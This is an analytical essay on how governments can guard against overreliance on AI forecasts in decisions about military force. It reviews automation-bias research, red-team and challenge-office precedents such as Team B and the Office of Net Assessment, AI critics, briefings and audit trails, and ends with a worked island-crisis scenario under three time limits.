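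Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who wrote down a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The method therefore suits a system whose reliability nobody knows, such as a forecaster of foreign leaders' intentions, better than one that has proved more reliable than its users.

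Explanations are the remedy officials ask for most readily, but they often backfire. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people used an AI's help to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, or to answer law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. In another experiment that year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, probably because they had too much to look at.

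Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI's advice. On difficult mazes, an explanation that showed the route reduced overreliance, because tracing it by eye took much less work than solving the maze. Similarly, an adviser can check "The missile crews are fuelling, see image 14" by looking at the image, but "The adversary's leadership perceives a closing window" gives the adviser nothing to check.

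*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) tested explanations on American intelligence professionals. In the first experiment, imagery analysts with an average of eight years' experience counted four-door cars in blurry satellite pictures. Some saw a single count from an AI system. Others saw estimates from six algorithms beside a table of statistics and worked out which one fitted best. Those who saw six estimates were off by 3.9 cars on average, and those who saw one were off by 6.1, although neither group followed the AI's count more closely than the other.

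The apparent benefit of explanations can't have come from the table teaching the analysts about the cars, because Hood had invented the AI's output, scattering its counts at random around the right answer. In a second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors looked for errors in written passages, and some could choose which format they received. Those with a choice did as well with the simple format as others did with the detailed one. Hood suspects that people just worked harder. Only 45% of those without a choice finished the task, compared with 89% of those with one, so the comparison of accuracy is shaky. Still, if effort explains the results, a ministry could get the same benefit by giving analysts something to do with the advice besides accept it.

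Hood also found that people who considered themselves non-experts accepted more of an AI's recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task, either from words to percentages or the reverse. The task was choosing which films to produce, which is very different from deciding whether to go to war. But it takes little effort to present forecasts in a crisis exactly as leaders saw them in exercises. Hood's main recommendation, to test the people and the software together, is also sound, because a system's own error rate doesn't measure how well its users will decide.

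A system can also state how uncertain it is. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people a language model's answers to medical questions. When answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the model less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Erskine advises designers to build in warnings about these systems' limits and to avoid making the systems seem human, but the wording that worked best in this study was the more human one. Holbrook's participants also deferred to a plain text box almost as much as to a humanoid robot, so making systems seem less human probably won't reduce deference much by itself.

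Uncertainty statements help only if they express more doubt when the system is more likely to be wrong. A 2025 paper by Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often language models were right, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. People judged a model's reliability better when the researchers matched its wording to its internal confidence. Developers can match stated uncertainty to accuracy when they have known answers to check against, but they have far fewer for questions such as whether a foreign government will back down.

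### People whose job is to disagree

A challenge function is a standing role or procedure for contesting assumptions and advice before a decision. It addresses groupthink and confirmation bias, which long predate AI, and Heng wants governments to extend it to machine output. Several precedents have a mixed record.

In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, examine the same evidence on Soviet strategic forces as its own analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, and its members already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agency did. The CIA revised its estimates afterwards, and Heng treats the exercise as a successful example of competition between analysts.

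Many of Team B's conclusions were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than double the real number. It found no evidence that the Soviets could track American submarines without using sound, and suggested that they might have already deployed a system for doing so precisely because there was no evidence of one. British officials reasoned similarly about Iraq in 2003, taking the absence of weapons as a sign of concealment. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently exaggerated how fast Moscow was modernising its nuclear forces, so Team B had been pushing the CIA further towards an error it was already making.

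Before the invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office under Douglas Feith concluded in its own assessments that Saddam Hussein had stronger links with al-Qaeda than the intelligence agencies thought the evidence supported. Feith defended this work as healthy criticism of the CIA, but the Pentagon's inspector general called it inappropriate in 2007. The office had started from the answer that powerful people wanted, and calling its work criticism made it look more independent than it was. A leader could misuse AI in the same way by asking a second model to challenge only unwelcome forecasts.

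The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment is a better precedent. President Nixon created it in 1973 to compare American military strength with that of other countries over the long term, and its job also included questioning assumptions. During the Cold War it argued that military spending was a heavier burden on the Soviet economy than the CIA believed, and in 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate. Andrew Krepinevich, who used to work in the office, defended it in a piece published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). He credits it with anticipating China's military challenge decades ahead, with only a dozen or so staff and a research budget of about $20 million. The New York Times (2025) reported that the office often took on high-risk research that sometimes produced no tangible or immediate result for the military.

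That made the Office of Net Assessment easy to close. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to close it, reassign its staff and cancel related contracts, according to a memo described in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) quoted the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that the office would be rebuilt "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". Hegseth restored it that October with a smaller budget. In August 2026 the department's list of key officials still placed "Net Assessment" under former and disestablished positions, though this may refer only to the director's old post (Department of Defense, 2026). An office that exists to question the department's priorities can hardly do so if it must also align with them, and its staff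 now know that they can be reassigned and their office closed.

Britain's main precedent is *The Good Operation*, a handbook for people planning military operations that the Ministry of Defence published in 2018 in response to the Iraq Inquiry. It encourages everyone to question the plan and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". It also recommends outside opinions, wargames and red teaming, in which an independent group attacks a plan as an opponent or critic would. Junior officials can cite the handbook when they object, but ministers can still exclude them from the relevant meetings.

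In 2022 the British defence ministry added the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which runs red teams and wargames, commissions outside work and has written a training pack on challenge with the Foreign Office. In 2025 Heng described it as part of current practice. Defence Intelligence, the ministry's intelligence service, supplies information that can rebut the office's reports, which seems particularly useful. Nobody was in a similar position to correct Feith's office before its claims reached senior officials.

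Where a government puts the red teams that challenge its thinking also matters. Heng cites the red-teaming expert Micah Zenko, who warns that people ignore a red team in an obscure corner of an organisation, while one too close to the centre starts to share the centre's views. He adds that the boss must want to hear bad news. Israel created a devil's-advocate unit in its military intelligence after the surprise attack of 1973. It still had such a unit in 2023, when Hamas's attack took it by surprise.

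In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member sincerely held a minority view than when someone played devil's advocate. A government can't always arrange for a sincere dissenter, but collecting written judgements before the meeting can also show who disagrees. The government could also have one person argue that the threat is overstated and another that it is understated, since having only the second could repeat what happened with Team B.

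### Software that contests the analysis

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, is paying for software that would do part of this job. Its REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis, and Sourcing Online) aims to build a language-model system that comments on an analyst's draft, pointing out evidence the analyst missed and identifying the strong and weak steps in the argument. The system could respond within minutes at any hour.

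A 2024 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gives some support to the idea. Groups made decisions with an AI's recommendation while a language model played devil's advocate. When the devil's advocate argued against the recommendation, groups showed signs of relying on the AI more appropriately, and their workload did not noticeably increase. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, heard a similar suggestion in their study of intelligence analysis. A system might ideally be "a bit feisty or argumentative" to make analysts consider their own biases.

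This safeguard fails if the critic makes the same mistakes as the system it criticises. Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, and a critic reading the same doctored intercept as the forecaster will probably find nothing wrong with it. The critic may also change its answer when a senior official disagrees. Governments can partly address these problems through organisation, by using a different model as the critic and giving it sources the forecaster did not have.

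Heng also hopes that adversarial training will make systems check their own recommendations. In adversarial training, developers show a model inputs altered to fool it, so that it learns to classify them correctly. This helps protect against an enemy who paints shapes on a roof to fool a model analysing satellite images, but it does not train a model to account for the possibility that Saddam Hussein had no weapons, because nobody had tampered with that evidence.

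### Briefings, records and rules

In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute published a report, commissioned by British intelligence bodies, on AI in national-security decisions. The report recommended offering leaders a short expert briefing immediately before any high-stakes meeting that depends on AI-assisted intelligence. The expert would explain what the system does and how far leaders can rely on its output, so they would not have to remember training from years earlier.

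Such information can make a difference, as it did to the West Point cadets. But the Institute made the briefings optional, and the leaders who most need one are likely to skip it. An expert from the team that built or bought the system may make it sound better than it is. It would be safer to make the briefing standard and have the challenge office give it.

An audit trail records who used which system at each stage of the analysis. It is meant to keep a machine's claim from being mistaken for an ordinary intelligence report, as seems to have happened with the Chinese ship. If the report had included a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, someone might have checked the manifest before aircraft took off. An audit trail is also meant to make people more careful. In a separate 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to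 answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

An audit trail can't show why a model gave its answer, and people can avoid it by using a phone. Its most serious weakness is that it is useless unless somebody reads it. In her brief for Erskine's report, Deeks recommends reviewing AI errors openly, as armed forces already do with civilian casualties.

These safeguards need rules, and rules take time to follow. The AI researcher Osonde Osoba argues in his brief that even a "parsimoniously specified" governance programme, meaning one with very few requirements, could foster a culture of accountability. He also describes how a slow process could weaken deterrence, because an adversary may expect a state that must complete lengthy checks to respond too late to a threat. A minimal standard is attractive because people might still follow it in a crisis. For advice on using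 force, such a standard might require a named official responsible for the system, a one-page record of how it has performed, and a log of its use.

A standard that short would miss a lot, such as a ministry starting to use a border-patrol system to plan first strikes. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, two engineers who contributed to the same report, recommend that trained experts assess a system's risks before anyone uses it and that governments decide beforehand which changes would require a new assessment. A new purpose should be one of those changes. They also suggest an independent regulator, like those that countries have for nuclear power. It would be harder to shut down than an internal office, which a minister can close with a memo, but intelligence agencies would resist giving it access.

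Allies could add another check. Heng notes that allies with different levels of skill and trust in AI may hesitate over a recommendation, which slows a joint decision and can prevent a hasty one. An ally's doubts are more useful if it has its own sources. German intelligence had doubts about Curveball, but American agencies still relied on his story.

### Three days, three hours and ten minutes

Suppose a forecasting system gives a 70% chance that a neighbour will land troops on a disputed island within a week. The navy proposes sinking the landing ships before they leave port. The national security adviser has to run the meeting where the prime minister will decide whether to approve the strike.

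With three days, she can use almost all of the safeguards. She first gives five advisers the raw intelligence without the forecast and asks each to write down a probability and a reason. They write 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%. The highest figure comes from the head of naval intelligence, who has seen a report of ammunition being loaded onto the ships. If all five had seen the system's 70% first, they might have written figures between 50% and 65%, and she would not have known that only one of them had a specific reason for concern.

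An expert then briefs the meeting on the system's record. The system has given figures of about 70% on 12 earlier occasions, and the neighbour landed troops on two of them. If 70% were accurate, there should have been about eight landings, and two or fewer would occur only about once in 5,000 times. The expert adds that the government reinforced the island on four of those occasions, which may have deterred a landing. Leaving those out gives two landings in eight, and a result this low would still occur only about once in 90 times if 70% were accurate. When the system gives a figure of about 70%, the actual chance of a landing seems to be closer to 25%, although eight cases are too few to be precise.

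On the second day, one small team makes the strongest case it can that the ships are preparing for an exercise, and another does the same for a coming landing. A language model generates 14 objections to the draft paper. An analyst rejects 12 and keeps two, one of which is that the paper counts the ammunition report twice. On the third day, the government asks an ally for its own assessment, and the prime minister calls the neighbour's leader. Before deciding, the prime minister writes down a reason that does not rely on the 70%.

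Three hours still leaves time for the written estimates, which take five minutes, and for the briefing, if the expert has the record ready. One experienced officer replaces the two teams and gets 15 minutes to argue against the leading view. The model can still generate objections to the draft, but an analyst has to sort them before they reach the meeting and may have time for only the first few. There is time to phone the ally, but not for the ally to produce a new assessment.

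With ten minutes there is hardly a meeting at all, and the safeguards that remain are those that someone prepared earlier.

| Safeguard | Three days | Three hours | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Yes, and time for a refresher | Whatever people already know | Whatever people already know |
| Own judgement first | Written, with reasons | Written, one line each | Spoken, before anyone reads out the forecast |
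| Expert briefing | Half an hour, with questions | Ten minutes | One line printed beside the forecast: "12 similar forecasts, 2 landings" |
| Human challenge | Two teams, arguing opposite cases | One officer | One question from the adviser |
| AI critic | Full review of the draft | A few sorted objections | No |
| Ally's view | Separate assessment | Phone call | No |
| Audit trail | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it records automatically |
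| Limits agreed in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most when time is shortest. The government could have decided months earlier that no AI forecast by itself would justify a first strike, and that a warning would automatically allow the navy to disperse its ships and reinforce the island's garrison. Those steps partly address Osoba's worry about slow procedures, because the neighbour can no longer count on the island being undefended while ministers deliberate. But the neighbour may see the reinforcements as preparation for an attack, so the government should telephone the neighbour to explain them.

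The adviser should use her one question to ask about the ten-minute deadline. The forecast covers a whole week, so nothing in it requires an answer that quickly. If the navy wants a quick answer because the ships will be harder to hit after dark, the deadline comes from the plan for a strike, and the prime minister can refuse the deadline and still have time to defend the island.
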